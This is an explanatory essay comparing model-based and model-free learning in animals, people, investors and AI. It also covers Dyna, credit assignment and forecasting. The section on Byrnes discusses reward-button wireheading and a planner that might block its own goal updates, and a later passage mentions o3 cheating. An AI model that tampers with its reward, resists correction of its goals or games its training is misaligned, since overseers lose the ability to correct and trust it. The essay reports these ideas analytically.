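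Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planner need not behave like this. The planner he describes can't look up the reward for an imagined event, so it has to learn from experience what to want. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, a simple updating process changes the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about. The agent's desires therefore attach to things in its world model, such as sweets or clean floors, and it makes plans to get those things.

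Such an agent could learn that a certain signal in its brain always accompanies sweets without starting to want the signal. It already expects the reward from the sweets, so, as in blocking, there is no prediction error to change its desires. Timing may also help, because credit tends to go to events just before the reward, not to the reward signal itself.

Byrnes doesn't claim that these effects rule out wireheading. If an unexpected reward arrives while the agent is thinking about the signal, the signal may gain some appeal. He expects this to usually produce a weak desire for reward alongside many other desires, as in people who like feeling good but also care about their friends. The robot that wants clean floors would leave the remote alone for now, but if it pressed the button by accident, the 95 unexpected extra points could teach it to want to press the button.

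A planner of this kind might also interfere with its reward to protect its present goals. If it understands that the updating process can change what it wants, it may try to stop that process. Byrnes compares this to how people feel about changes in themselves. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would object to anything that made him gradually stop loving his children. His argument rests on how such an algorithm would work and on comparisons with people, and he reports no experiments. The argument also leaves the planner that maximises predicted reward as exposed as before.

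### Words and rewards

A purely model-free learner is hard to deceive because a lie can affect it only by changing what it does or what rewards it receives. Two such learners that take the same actions and receive the same rewards will end up with the same values, whatever anyone has told them. The experiments with false advice show that people don't fully meet this condition.

The same definition implies that anyone who controls such a learner's rewards can deceive it into almost any preference, often quickly. Suppose the commuter values the bridge at 10 points and the tunnel at 6, and a swindler secretly raises the reward for two tunnel trips to 20 points each. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tunnel's value rises to 8.8 and then to 11.04, so the commuter switches to the tunnel. A planner that discovered the swindle could leave those two rewards out of its estimate of the tunnel, but the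 model-free commuter can't, because it stores only one number for each route.

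## When is each way of learning the better choice?

Model-free learning works best when an agent faces the same choice many times, soon sees the result each time, and can make mistakes without serious harm. Planning works best when the agent has little experience with the choice but has a reasonably accurate model of what each option would lead to. The table lists the most important conditions.

| Condition | Favours model-free learning | Favours planning |
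|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Hundreds | None or a few |
| Feedback | Quick and clear | Slow or noisy |
| Surroundings | Stable | Change in ways the agent can see or hear about |
| Goals | Fixed | Change often |
| One bad error | Costs little | Could be ruinous |
| Time to think | Little | Plenty |
| Less trustworthy source | What others say | The rewards |

### How much experience is enough?

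Suppose one route is a minute faster than another on average, but the time on each varies from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes. A commuter who compares the average times needs about 135 trips by each route to have a 95 per cent chance of picking the faster one. If the standard deviation were one minute, six trips by each would be enough.

A planner that timed the routes in the same way would need just as many trips. But it can also use evidence from sources other than its own trips, such as a map, a timetable or a neighbour's account. That evidence matters most when conditions change quickly. If roadworks alter the traffic every month, averages from 270 trips will be out of date before the commuter has finished collecting them.

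Delayed results make learning slower still. If a daily choice shows its effects after a month, the learner makes about thirty more choices before the first result arrives, and then has to work out which choice caused it. A model-free learner also can discover that an action is disastrous only by taking it, unless it has already learned from something similar.

### Why a model needs less experience

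*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a trade-off between learning time and decision time. Model-based methods usually need fewer examples than model-free methods but take longer to make each choice.

A single model can serve many goals. Suppose a town has 100 junctions with four turnings each. A map of where each turning leads has 400 entries. A table of values for reaching one destination also has 400 entries, so an agent that only ever goes to one place saves no space by storing a map. An agent that might have to go to any of the 100 junctions would need 100 such tables, with 40,000 values in total, or just the one map with 400 entries.

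When the goal is fixed and the agent treats every situation separately, the proven advantage of a model is modest. In 2021 Gen Li and colleagues showed that plain Q-learning can need more data than the best possible method by a factor proportional to the effective horizon. Both model-based methods and some improved versions of Q-learning can reach the best possible rate.

A model-based learner can need far less data than a model-free one when a world has many parts that follow simple rules. For example, a control panel with 20 on/off switches has more than a million possible settings, but if each switch affects only its own lamp, a learner designed to use that fact has just 20 small rules to learn. In 2019 Wen Sun and colleagues proved that in some worlds where each feature depends on only a few others, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps for a model-free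 learner, but far more slowly for a model-based one.

That proof uses a narrow definition of "model-free", under which the learner's only information about each situation is the values that its candidate value functions assign to it. The model-based learner is also given advance information about which features affect which. The result therefore shows how much a correct assumption about structure can help. A learner built on the false assumption that the 20 switches were independent would not benefit in this way.

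A model can also generalise further because the rules of a world are often simpler than the values they produce. The rules of chess fit on a page, but no short formula gives the value of every position. In 2020 Kefan Dong and colleagues proved that the best possible value function can be far more complex than the rules, even in a world with a single continuous variable. A learner with limited memory may therefore be able to represent the rules accurately but not the values.

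### Judging a learner by its reward

Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. This standard applies to model-based learners as well as model-free ones, even though it doesn't measure whether the learner predicts anything correctly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has pointed out that the algorithms she uses to prove limits on regret are model-based.

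An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps a list of possible models, with a probability for each. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then updates the probabilities with what it has seen. For example, a commuter who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bridge has reopened would, about three times in ten, act as if it had. Picking models at random makes the agent explore, and it explores less as it becomes more certain.

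A good score therefore does not show how a learner works. Kosoy says she doesn't directly care about the distinction between model-based and model-free learning, because she wants to specify what an agent should achieve before asking what happens inside it.

### Letting the less uncertain estimate decide

An agent that has both a model and stored values needs a way to choose between them when their estimates differ. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain follows whichever estimate is less uncertain. Stored values are uncertain when the agent has little experience. Planning with the model makes better use of limited experience, but its estimates remain uncertain because the agent can't calculate every consequence and has to take shortcuts.

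Suppose the reward for a route varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the planner's shortcuts give its estimate an error of 1 point no matter how many trips it has made. The stored average of past rewards has a standard error of 4/√n after n trips. After four trips that error is 2 points, so the planner's estimate is the better choice. The errors are equal at 16 trips, and after that the stored average is more reliable.

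This could explain why Adams's rats ignored devaluation after long training. It also suggests that actions further from a reward should become habits sooner. If a plan has four stages and each adds an independent error of 1 point, the plan's total error is 2 points, and the stored value becomes more reliable after only four trips. Balleine and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they favour a different explanation. Their rats stopped performing the action next to the spoiled food but kept performing the one before it.

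In a related 2014 theory, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty measured each system's reliability by the size of its recent prediction errors. Kool and colleagues report that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked this measure.

Choosing the less uncertain estimate works only if the agent knows how uncertain each one is. An agent that plans with a wrong map may be very sure of its route, and a stored value for a route that has been stable for years will still look reliable on the morning a bridge on that route closes.

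### When planning isn't worth the effort

Kool and colleagues propose that people also consider the time and attention that planning takes, which they could use for something else. If an agent can earn 2 points a second by habit, it gives up 6 points by planning for three seconds. Under this account, people plan when they expect the extra reward to outweigh the effort.

The standard two-step task is a poor place to test this because planning barely increases reward there. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated players ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based and found no systematic relationship between planning and reward. Among 197 real players, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Among other problems, the first choice in the task has too little effect on the reward, and a result of treasure or nothing gives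 little information about how good a planet currently is.

In the redesigned task, each round begins in one of two places, each with its own pair of spaceships. One ship in each pair always flies to the first planet and the other always flies to the second. The number of points each planet gives changes over time, and a single visit shows its current value. A planner who finds a high-scoring planet from one starting place immediately knows which ship to take from the other, while a model-free player has to learn about each pair of ships separately. Planning raised rewards in simulations of this task, and among 184 people the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55.

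People also planned more in the new task. They may have noticed that planning earned them more reward, but the new task also had negative rewards and flights with fixed destinations, either of which might have made them think harder. So in 2017 the group varied the stakes at random, making some rounds worth five times as much as others. People planned more in the high-stakes rounds of the new task, but not in those of the standard task.

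The cost-benefit account predicts this difference. Suppose the effort of planning is equivalent to losing 1 point, and planning improves the result by 0.3 points. Planning isn't worth the effort at those stakes, but it is when the stakes are five times higher, because the improvement is then 1.5 points. If planning doesn't improve the result, it isn't worth the effort at any stakes. A rule of thinking harder whenever more money is at stake would have increased planning in both tasks. Uncertainty alone can't explain the results either, because higher stakes don't make either system's estimates more accurate.

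*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also notes that the original task lacked an incentive to plan. A person with a low planning score on that task may therefore be unable to plan, or may have found that planning isn't worth the effort.

One problem with this account is that working out whether planning is worthwhile is itself a kind of planning, so the agent would also have to decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on. Kool and colleagues suggest that people avoid this regress by learning from experience how much planning helps in each kind of task, after subtracting the effort it takes, which would mean that they use model-free learning to decide when to plan.

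### Must a flexible agent have a model?

An agent that can pursue enough different goals may have no choice between the two methods. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that the policy of such an agent must contain an accurate model of its surroundings, even if nobody designed the agent to learn one.

The theorem covers agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal may have several steps in a fixed order, or offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of possible situations, and the agent must always be able to tell which one it is in. It must be possible to get from any situation to any other, and the probabilities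 of each action's outcomes in a given situation must never change.

The proof gives a way to extract the model by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and an experimenter wants to know whether the agent's policy reflects this. The agent must try the lever 100 times and can aim for either "the door opens more than 60 times" or "the door opens 60 times or fewer". Its first action must show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will choose "more than 60". If the experimenter changes the number to 80, the agent will choose "80 or fewer". The experimenter raises the number step by step until the agent switches, at about 70.

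If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular situation, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The table gives this limit in percentage points for an event whose true probability is 50 per cent.

| Steps in the longest goals | Best possible agent | At least half as successful | At least a tenth as successful |
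|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 32 | 71 |
| 101 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But that model may still miss rare events, including disasters that someone might want it to predict. If an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, the error limit for a perfect agent with 101-step goals is 1.4 percentage points, so the agent's policy need not show that the event can happen at all.

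Richens and colleagues tested the method in a small random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the extracted models was still low, and it fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. The theorem also gives no reason to avoid a specialist with one fixed goal, such as the commuter who only wants to get to work.

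Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This holds for what an agent's policy contains, but not necessarily for how the agent learned or how it chooses actions. An immense table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy their theorem, because an experimenter could recover a model of the environment by querying the table. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

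### Planning that nobody programmed

Better evidence that model-free training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by model-free methods. The network had no built-in simulator, but it solved more levels when given extra steps of computation before it moved.

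In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the internal activity of a network of this kind and could tell from it which squares the player would later cross and in which direction it would push each box. The network extended and revised these routes as it ran. When they altered the activity to represent a different route, the player often took that one, which suggests that the network was using the plan to choose its moves. Another group found that such a network sometimes moved the player in circles at the start of a level. It did this less when they gave it extra computation first, so the circling seems to have provided time to plan.

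This evidence comes from one game and one type of network, whose repeated steps of computation suit it well to planning. But it shows that model-free training can produce an agent that isn't itself model-free.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a long disagreement about human experts. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition had documented how often confident experts are wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust when the surroundings contain reliable cues to what will happen next and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

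Nurses and fire commanders often meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts usually don't. Chance doesn't rule out good intuition, since a poker player can learn which hands are strong even though the cards are random. The same professional may have good intuition in one part of a job and poor intuition in another. For example, a therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark but may never learn how the patient is doing ten years later.

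Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not good evidence that an intuition is right. They repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself. His feedback was clear and consistent, and it made him more confident every time. A model of how typhoid spreads would have exposed his mistake, but more practice would not have.

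Expert intuition can include some model-based planning. In Klein's account, a fire commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, which brings one suitable response to mind, and then tests that response by imagining carrying it out before giving the order.

### Investors with poor models

In the stock market, feedback is noisy, yet people must act. *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (Barberis and Jin, 2023) simulates 300,000 investors who divide their money each year between shares and a safe asset. A model-free investor stores a value for each possible division, such as 20 or 80 per cent in shares, and updates that value with the return the division earned. A model-based investor estimates the probabilities of future returns from past returns, but gives too much weight to recent years.

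Model-based and model-free investors can react differently to the same news. Suppose both hold 20 per cent of their money in shares and the market rises. The model-based investor expects more good years and buys more shares, while the model-free investor has just been rewarded for holding 20 per cent and tends to stay there.

The table shows the average yearly return above that of the safe asset. In some simulations, years of high returns tended to come before years of lower returns, and vice versa.

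| Market and learners | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Each year independent | 1.72% | 1.58% |
| Returns reverse, neither learner tracks this | 1.61% | 0.96% |
| Returns reverse, both learners track it | 1.77% | 1.94% |

In the middle row, the planner does worse because it buys after good years, just before returns fall. The model-free investor makes a milder version of the same mistake because it learns so slowly. When both learners can take account of the reversals, the planner does better. So the quality of the model matters more here than whether the investor has one.

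Slow learning also has a serious drawback. In another simulation, investors could put either everything or nothing into shares. Among the model-free investors, 43 per cent stayed out of the market for at least four-fifths of the 30 years, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the planners. This is the hot stove effect again, since an investor who sells everything after one bad year stops learning about shares.

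Barberis and Jin also estimated how much weight real investors give to each kind of learning. The weights that best fit surveys and investment data were 0.38 for model-based learning and 0.62 for model-free learning. In a later version of the paper, Barberis and Jin (2026) compared their account with one in which investors don't pay attention. Inattention explained some of the same behaviour, such as leaving investments unchanged for years, but it was worse at explaining why people respond more to returns they have lived through than to earlier ones.

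This is still indirect evidence that investors learn in a model-free way. A more direct test would be whether people go back to the specific ways of dividing their money that once earned them good returns. That would require records of many individuals' holdings and returns over many years.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Trial and error can also produce good designs when nobody involved has a good model. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people in chains of five a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five tries, then passed on the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person in the chain.

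A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the centre and how they are balanced when it starts to roll. The wheels became faster along the chains, but when the researchers showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, those at the end of a chain did no better than those at the beginning. People had kept the settings that worked and changed them a little, without learning why they worked.

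In a second version, each person also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most theories covered only one of the two causes, and people who received such a theory explored a narrower range of settings. A partial model can lead people to explore less than they would with no model, because it makes the other possibilities seem not worth trying.

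But when François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021, they found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheels. The original result shows at most that understanding isn't necessary for this kind of progress.

The task also suited trial and error unusually well, because a run took seconds, the timer gave an exact result and a bad design did no harm. But if the researchers had then asked for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom, a person who understood the two causes could have used that knowledge at once, while someone who had only inherited good settings would have had to start again.

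### Three decisions

Most of the conditions favour model-free learning for a daily routine such as the commute, and planning is useful mainly for exceptions. Suppose checking the traffic news each morning takes effort worth 0.1 points, and a commuter who never checks loses 18 points to a closed bridge before switching to the tunnel. Checking every day is worthwhile only if the bridge closes at least once in every 180 trips. (This ignores the further loss if the commuter never finds out that the bridge has reopened.) Planning would become the better choice if an automatic alert made checking effortless, or if the commuter had an appointment on the other side of town.

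Selling a house to move abroad is different because the owner may do it only once and can't easily undo it. The owner has no stored value for this choice, and a strong feeling about it comes from other experiences that may not be similar. A model is the better guide, but its errors also matter more. An owner who has compared ten countries should expect the best-looking one to be worse than it seems.

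The owner may also be able to get some experience before committing, by trying out part of the decision. Suppose the move is equally likely to be worth 50 points or −40, so it is worth 5 on average. Renting abroad for a summer would lower the total by 3 points but show which of the two it is. The owner would then move only if the summer went well. This plan is worth 22 points on average (half of 50, minus 3), compared with 5 for moving without a trial.

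When an adviser earns a commission, the better way to learn depends on how soon the client sees a reliable result. A diner can judge a waiter's recommendations within the hour, so the diner can ignore the waiter's motives and learn from the food. A person buying a pension may wait thirty years for the result and can't repeat the choice, so they have more reason to consider the adviser's motives.

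The pension buyer does better with a model of the adviser. Suppose 40 of every 100 products suit the client, and the adviser recommends all 40 along with 48 of the other 60. A recommendation then raises the chance that a product is suitable only from 40 per cent to about 45 per cent (40 of 88). A warning is far more informative, because none of the 12 products the adviser warns against is suitable.

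If the adviser also writes the yearly statements, the client should get the figures from someone who doesn't earn the commission.

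## How can each way of learning correct the other?

An agent with both a world model and a record of its rewards can use each to check the other, but it needs a rule for what to do when they conflict. In June 2020 a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Don't punish yourself for bad luck*, apparently the AI researcher Abram Demski, described two such rules. One is to abandon any model that keeps leading to losses, however true it seems. The other is to judge beliefs only by how well they predict, and to let reward affect only actions. The commenter found both rules somewhat distasteful.

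### Losing a well-played game

A card player believes her strategy wins 60 per cent of games. She plays a game well but loses. If she learned only from the result, she would trust every choice she made in that game a little less, including the good ones. According to the comment, she should ask only whether she could have done better with the information she had.

The essay itself gives similar advice, based on economics. An employer who can't see how hard employees work may pay them by results, so a hard-working employee earns less after bad luck. A person who can see her own effort has no such reason to punish herself for bad luck. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that people often can't tell bad luck from a bad model or bad play, so they should reward good results, punish bad ones and let repetition even out the luck.

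The card player has this difficulty, because her judgment that she played well comes from the model that may be wrong. The first rule lets her ignore one loss but not a long series of them. Suppose she gives up her strategy after a fixed number of losses in a row. The table shows how many games she plays, on average, before giving it up.

| Losses in a row | If the strategy wins 60% | If it wins 40% |
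|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 games | 17 games |
| 6 | 405 games | 51 games |
| 8 | 2,541 games | 146 games |

A strict limit makes her drop a good strategy too soon, and a lenient one makes her keep a bad strategy too long. She would do better to play 100 games and drop the strategy if she wins fewer than 50. This rule gives the wrong answer less than 3 per cent of the time, whether the strategy is good or bad. But few important decisions come up 100 times. The rule also doesn't show which part of the model failed, so she may throw out a sound theory of bidding along with a bad theory of bluffing.

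Something like the first rule operates in whole economies. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets and evolution as slow, reliable checks on the faster learning within them. Managers can plan by any theory they like, but a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes.

Under the second rule, a loss still counts as evidence. Suppose the player thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her strategy wins 60 per cent of games and a 20 per cent chance that it wins only 40 per cent. One loss lowers the first probability from 80 to 73 per cent, and ten losses in a row lower it to about 6 per cent. So under this rule too, she gives up on a model if she keeps losing, as long as the model predicted that she would win.

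The second rule fails when the more accurate model is the less useful one. Suppose model A predicts 90 per cent of an opponent's ordinary plays but only half of the bluffs, while model B predicts 85 per cent of ordinary plays and 80 per cent of bluffs. If there are 19 ordinary plays for every bluff, A is right 88 per cent of the time and B 85 per cent. Choosing by accuracy alone would favour A, even if the bluffs decide who wins.

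The rule also limits her choice to models she has thought of. If her opponent marks the cards and none of her models allows for cheating, she will keep the most accurate one and go on losing. The first rule would get her to change something even if she never guessed the cause.

### Why actions are harder to correct than predictions

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski explains why an agent might want to keep reward from influencing its predictions. He says that outcomes show an agent which way to correct its predictions, but rewards alone don't show it which way to change its actions. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance and then sees it rain knows to raise the forecast. A player who wins 3 points doesn't know which of her decisions earned them, or whether another decision would have earned 5. An agent that learns to act usually has to use something that has learned to predict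 to work out how to change its actions, as an actor uses its critic.

Policy-gradient methods partly avoid this, but only if similar situations recur. Demski also discusses a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that doesn't require separate episodes but still assumes that good strategies reliably earn more reward. The agent decides how long to test each change in its strategy. If its average reward during the test is below its lifetime average, it undoes the change. Demski compares this to a person who responds to a rough period by forgetting everything they have learned since some point before it began.

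This agent fails if its reward falls by one point a day whatever it does. Its recent average reward is then always lower than its lifetime average, so it undoes even its best discoveries. A planner that had noticed the steady fall could subtract it before comparing strategies.

Rewarding a belief for the success that follows it can also reward beliefs that contributed nothing. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on programs made of many small rules. When a rule produced a good result, it received credit and passed some back to the rule that had activated it. This encouraged useful chains of rules, but it also rewarded parasitic ones. In a card-playing program, for example, one rule might recognise a strong hand and activate another that raises the bet. A third rule that only passed the signal between them could collect a share of the credit for every win.

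A belief can do the same when rewards strengthen a person's beliefs. The player may believe that her strategy fails only when she doubts it. Every win then strengthens the belief, and she blames every loss on her doubts. If she recorded her doubts before each game and scored the belief as a prediction, it would gain strength only if she lost more often when she had doubts.

### Must beliefs and rewards stay apart?

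Parasites are a reason to build an agent in two layers, a lower one that learns only to predict and an upper one that uses those predictions to learn which actions bring reward. Demski thinks this arrangement may be unavoidable but finds it unsatisfying. An agent can't predict everything, so practical concerns have to influence which predictions it works on and how much computation it spends on them, and a strict barrier between the layers prevents that. He also finds it odd that an agent whose only goal is reward should contain a part that pursues accuracy instead. He presents these ideas as intuition and conjecture.

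The oddness need not matter in practice. A pocket calculator is useful to a shopkeeper even though it has no wish for profit. The practical objection is stronger, but the card player can meet much of it by using reward to decide how much each prediction counts, while still judging the predictions by their accuracy. If each bluff matters ten times as much as an ordinary play, she can count it ten times when she scores her models. Model A then scores 76 per cent and model B 83, so she picks B, the more useful model, without rewarding either for predicting what she wants to happen.

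This works only if the weight depends on the question and not on the answer. If she looked at good news more often than bad, or gave it more weight, her forecasts would become too hopeful. Using reward only to choose the questions reduces the conflict between the two rules, but she still has no model of the marked cards.

### Using a model to give credit

A model can help a reward-driven learner decide which actions deserve credit. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that the most common methods give more credit to actions closer in time to a result, which may be too simple for complex environments. Hindsight methods instead use a model to work out which earlier actions mattered to the result.

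For example, the card player wears a lucky hat in half her games and plays aggressively in half. Looking back at her wins, she finds that she wore the hat in 50 per cent of them and played aggressively in 70 per cent. The hat was no more common in her wins than in her games overall, so she gives it no credit, even if, whenever she won wearing it, she had put it on just before. With only a few games, however, the hat could still look useful by chance.

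A model can also run backwards, from a situation to what might have led to it. When a bridge closes, a backward model can find the junctions that lead to it, so the agent can lower the values stored for them. A forward model starts at a junction and predicts where each turn leads. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) compares the two kinds of planning and describes them as complementary.

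### Practising in imagination

In 1990 Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a method that uses a model to supply a model-free learner with extra experience. After each real action, the agent updates that action's stored value in the usual way and records the result in its model. It then picks actions it has taken before, looks up what the model predicts for each, and updates their stored values as if it had just taken them again.

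Dyna would have helped the commuter who wasted seven trips by turning left at the junction towards the closed bridge. With Dyna, the commuter would make one real trip, then rehearse the turn and the crossing six times that evening. The value of turning left would fall to 5.8, below the tunnel's 6, so the commuter would take the tunnel the next morning.

The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* compares Q-learning and Dyna in a maze. Q-learning took 531,000 steps of experience to find the best policy, and Dyna took 62,000. But Dyna updated its values about 3.1 million times, while Q-learning made one update per step. Dyna therefore made about five extra updates for each real step it saved, which suits a robot that moves slowly but computes fast.

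Rehearsal can also make a learner overreact to a one-off event. Suppose the bridge was closed for only one morning. A model-free commuter lowers the bridge's value from 10 to 8, crosses again the next day, and the value begins to recover. The simplest version of Dyna stores only the latest result of each action, so six rehearsals lower the value to 2.1 and the commuter stops using the bridge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that one incorrect entry in the model can reinforce a wrong value many times. A model that recorded how often the bridge closes would avoid this mistake, but it would take longer to reflect a permanent closure.

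Modern programs limit the damage by keeping imagined runs short. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) describes Model-Based Policy Optimization, a widely studied method. It trains an ensemble of models, starts short imagined runs from situations the agent has actually visited, and mixes the results with real data to train an actor and a critic. On OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, it often beats model-free methods.

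That success doesn't carry over well to other tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested methods of this kind on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and uses the same physics software. Adding imagined data made performance significantly worse on most of these tasks, and newer techniques meant to fix such problems didn't help consistently. For each new kind of task, imagined practice therefore has to be tested against a learner that uses only real experience.

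### Do people rehearse like this?

Kool and colleagues describe a series of experiments from 2014 in which Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto tested whether people learn as Dyna does. People first learned that each of two actions, A and B, led to a different second situation. They then learned that A paid more than B. Later, without choosing between A and B, they learned that the situation after B was better than the one after A. Finally, they chose between A and B again, knowing that only this choice would earn money.

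A simple model-free learner should have kept choosing A because it had never experienced B followed by the better situation. A planner should have done the same because the second situation no longer counted. Under Dyna, choices should shift towards B, because rehearsal joins the separate experiences and raises B's stored value. People did shift towards B, and the shift was greater after a short rest and smaller if they'd had a distracting task while learning about the second situations. Distraction during the final choices made no difference, which suggests that people were using values they had already revised.

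Rest may therefore give people time to update their habits. In this experiment, however, the shift was a mistake, because A still gave more reward. The rehearsed values still included rewards that people knew they would not receive.

### Planning until a stored value takes over

An agent can also plan a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for everything after that. With two choices at each step, searching three steps instead of ten cuts the number of plans from 1,024 to eight. This saves time and limits the build-up of model errors. In many planners built on actor-critic learning, the critic supplies the value of the situation in which each plan ends.

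The stored value adds its own errors. A commuter who hears that the bridge is closed, but plans only one step past the junction, may stop the search at the approach road and use its old value of 10. Planning one step further would take the closure into account. The search has to reach the part of the world that has changed, and the agent may not know how far ahead that is.

Search and a learned value can also fail together. In 2022 researchers trained a program that usually beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs at the board game Go, by leading it into positions it evaluated wrongly. KataGo searched many moves ahead, but its search relied on those same evaluations.

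People seem to combine planning and stored values in a similar way. Kool and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Mehdi Keramati and others that added a third step to the two-step task. People's choices looked model-based with respect to the second step and model-free with respect to the third. Under time pressure, their choices looked model-free with respect to both.

An agent may also use stored values to choose its goals, and planning to work out how to reach them. A journalist knows from experience that interviews are worth getting, but has to plan how to get each one. In 2015 Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this with a task in which each action usually led to either a blue or a red situation. Occasionally an action meant to reach blue led to green instead, and the person found a reward there. This reward affected how often people later chose a different action that also usually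 led to blue. They had credited the reward to blue, their goal, even though they had reached green. An agent can therefore misjudge the value of a goal and still plan well for reaching it.

### Language models trained by reward

Language models combine the two kinds of learning in another way. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, where the text that follows is the right answer. Developers then train the model with rewards, for instance for answers that people prefer or that a checking program accepts. This differs from the two-layer design because the rewards change the network that learned to predict.

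Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) criticise this training in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* because it typically uses the predictor as "a mere initialization for the policy". Developers then train the policy to do better on past experience, although they could use the predictor to work out how the future will differ. This matters most when other agents are learning too. For example, a program that sells goods may learn that high prices earn more while its customers are learning to shop elsewhere. By the time they leave, training has strengthened a policy of charging too much.

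They propose agents that keep predicting both the world and their own actions, and use those predictions to choose a policy. They prove that such an agent's predictions approach the truth if its initial hypotheses include a correct account of the world. The card player had no such hypothesis when her opponent marked the cards. Much of the paper is about making that condition hold for idealised agents that consider every world a computer could simulate. Considering so many worlds is far beyond what a practical system can do.

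Reward training can damage a predictor. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reward training, but less closely afterwards. The knowledge doesn't necessarily disappear, however, since o3 could recognise its own cheating when METR asked about it. A model trained by reward can also reason about consequences while it works on a task. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to how developers train these agents than to what the trained agents can do.

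### Writing forecasts down

People can record a forecast before they know the result, even though they can't redesign their brains to separate their beliefs from their wishes. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. If the card player gives herself a 60 per cent chance, she scores 0.16 when she wins and 0.36 when she loses. If 60 per cent is correct, her average is 0.24, but it would be 0.33 if she said 90 per cent every time. She gets the best average by giving the true probability, and losing a well-played game worsens it only a little.

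A few forecasts are enough to reveal gross overconfidence. If she gives herself a 90 per cent chance of winning each of 20 games and wins only 12, her forecasts are almost certainly too high, because accurate forecasts would be followed by that few wins less than once in a thousand sets of 20. Smaller errors take more games to detect. If she says 70 per cent when her true chance is 60 per cent, she needs about 84 games before the gap is twice what luck typically produces.

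A planner can also use records to correct her estimates when she doesn't know what is wrong with her model. Suppose the projects she chose took 30 weeks on average when she had expected 20. She can increase her next estimate by half without finding out which assumption failed.

*Reward Good Bets That Had Bad Outcomes* recommends estimating the chance of success in advance, keeping a log of failed bets and setting a target for the number of failures. This advice comes from personal experience, not an experiment. A target for failures is also open to reward hacking, since someone who wants 20 rejections can get them by applying for hopeless jobs. Estimating the odds before each application would reveal this.

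### Testing the most promising plans

An agent can use a model to choose which plans to try, then use a small trial to correct the model before committing to a plan. The table uses the earlier example of ten plans whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and whose estimates have errors of the same size. It assumes that a trial reveals a plan's true value.

| How the planner chooses | Average true value of the chosen plan |
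|---|---|
| Tries three plans at random and keeps the best | 0.85 |
| Picks the highest estimate, with no trial | 1.09 |
| Tries the three with the highest estimates and keeps the best | About 1.4 |
| Tries all ten and keeps the best | 1.54 |

Three well-chosen trials give most of the benefit of ten. The trials have to be real, as Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with *Doom* showed. A trial is less useful when it differs from the full commitment. A week of good sales at a market stall, for example, may come from curiosity that will fade too soon to support a shop.

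### Tossing a coin over a ritual

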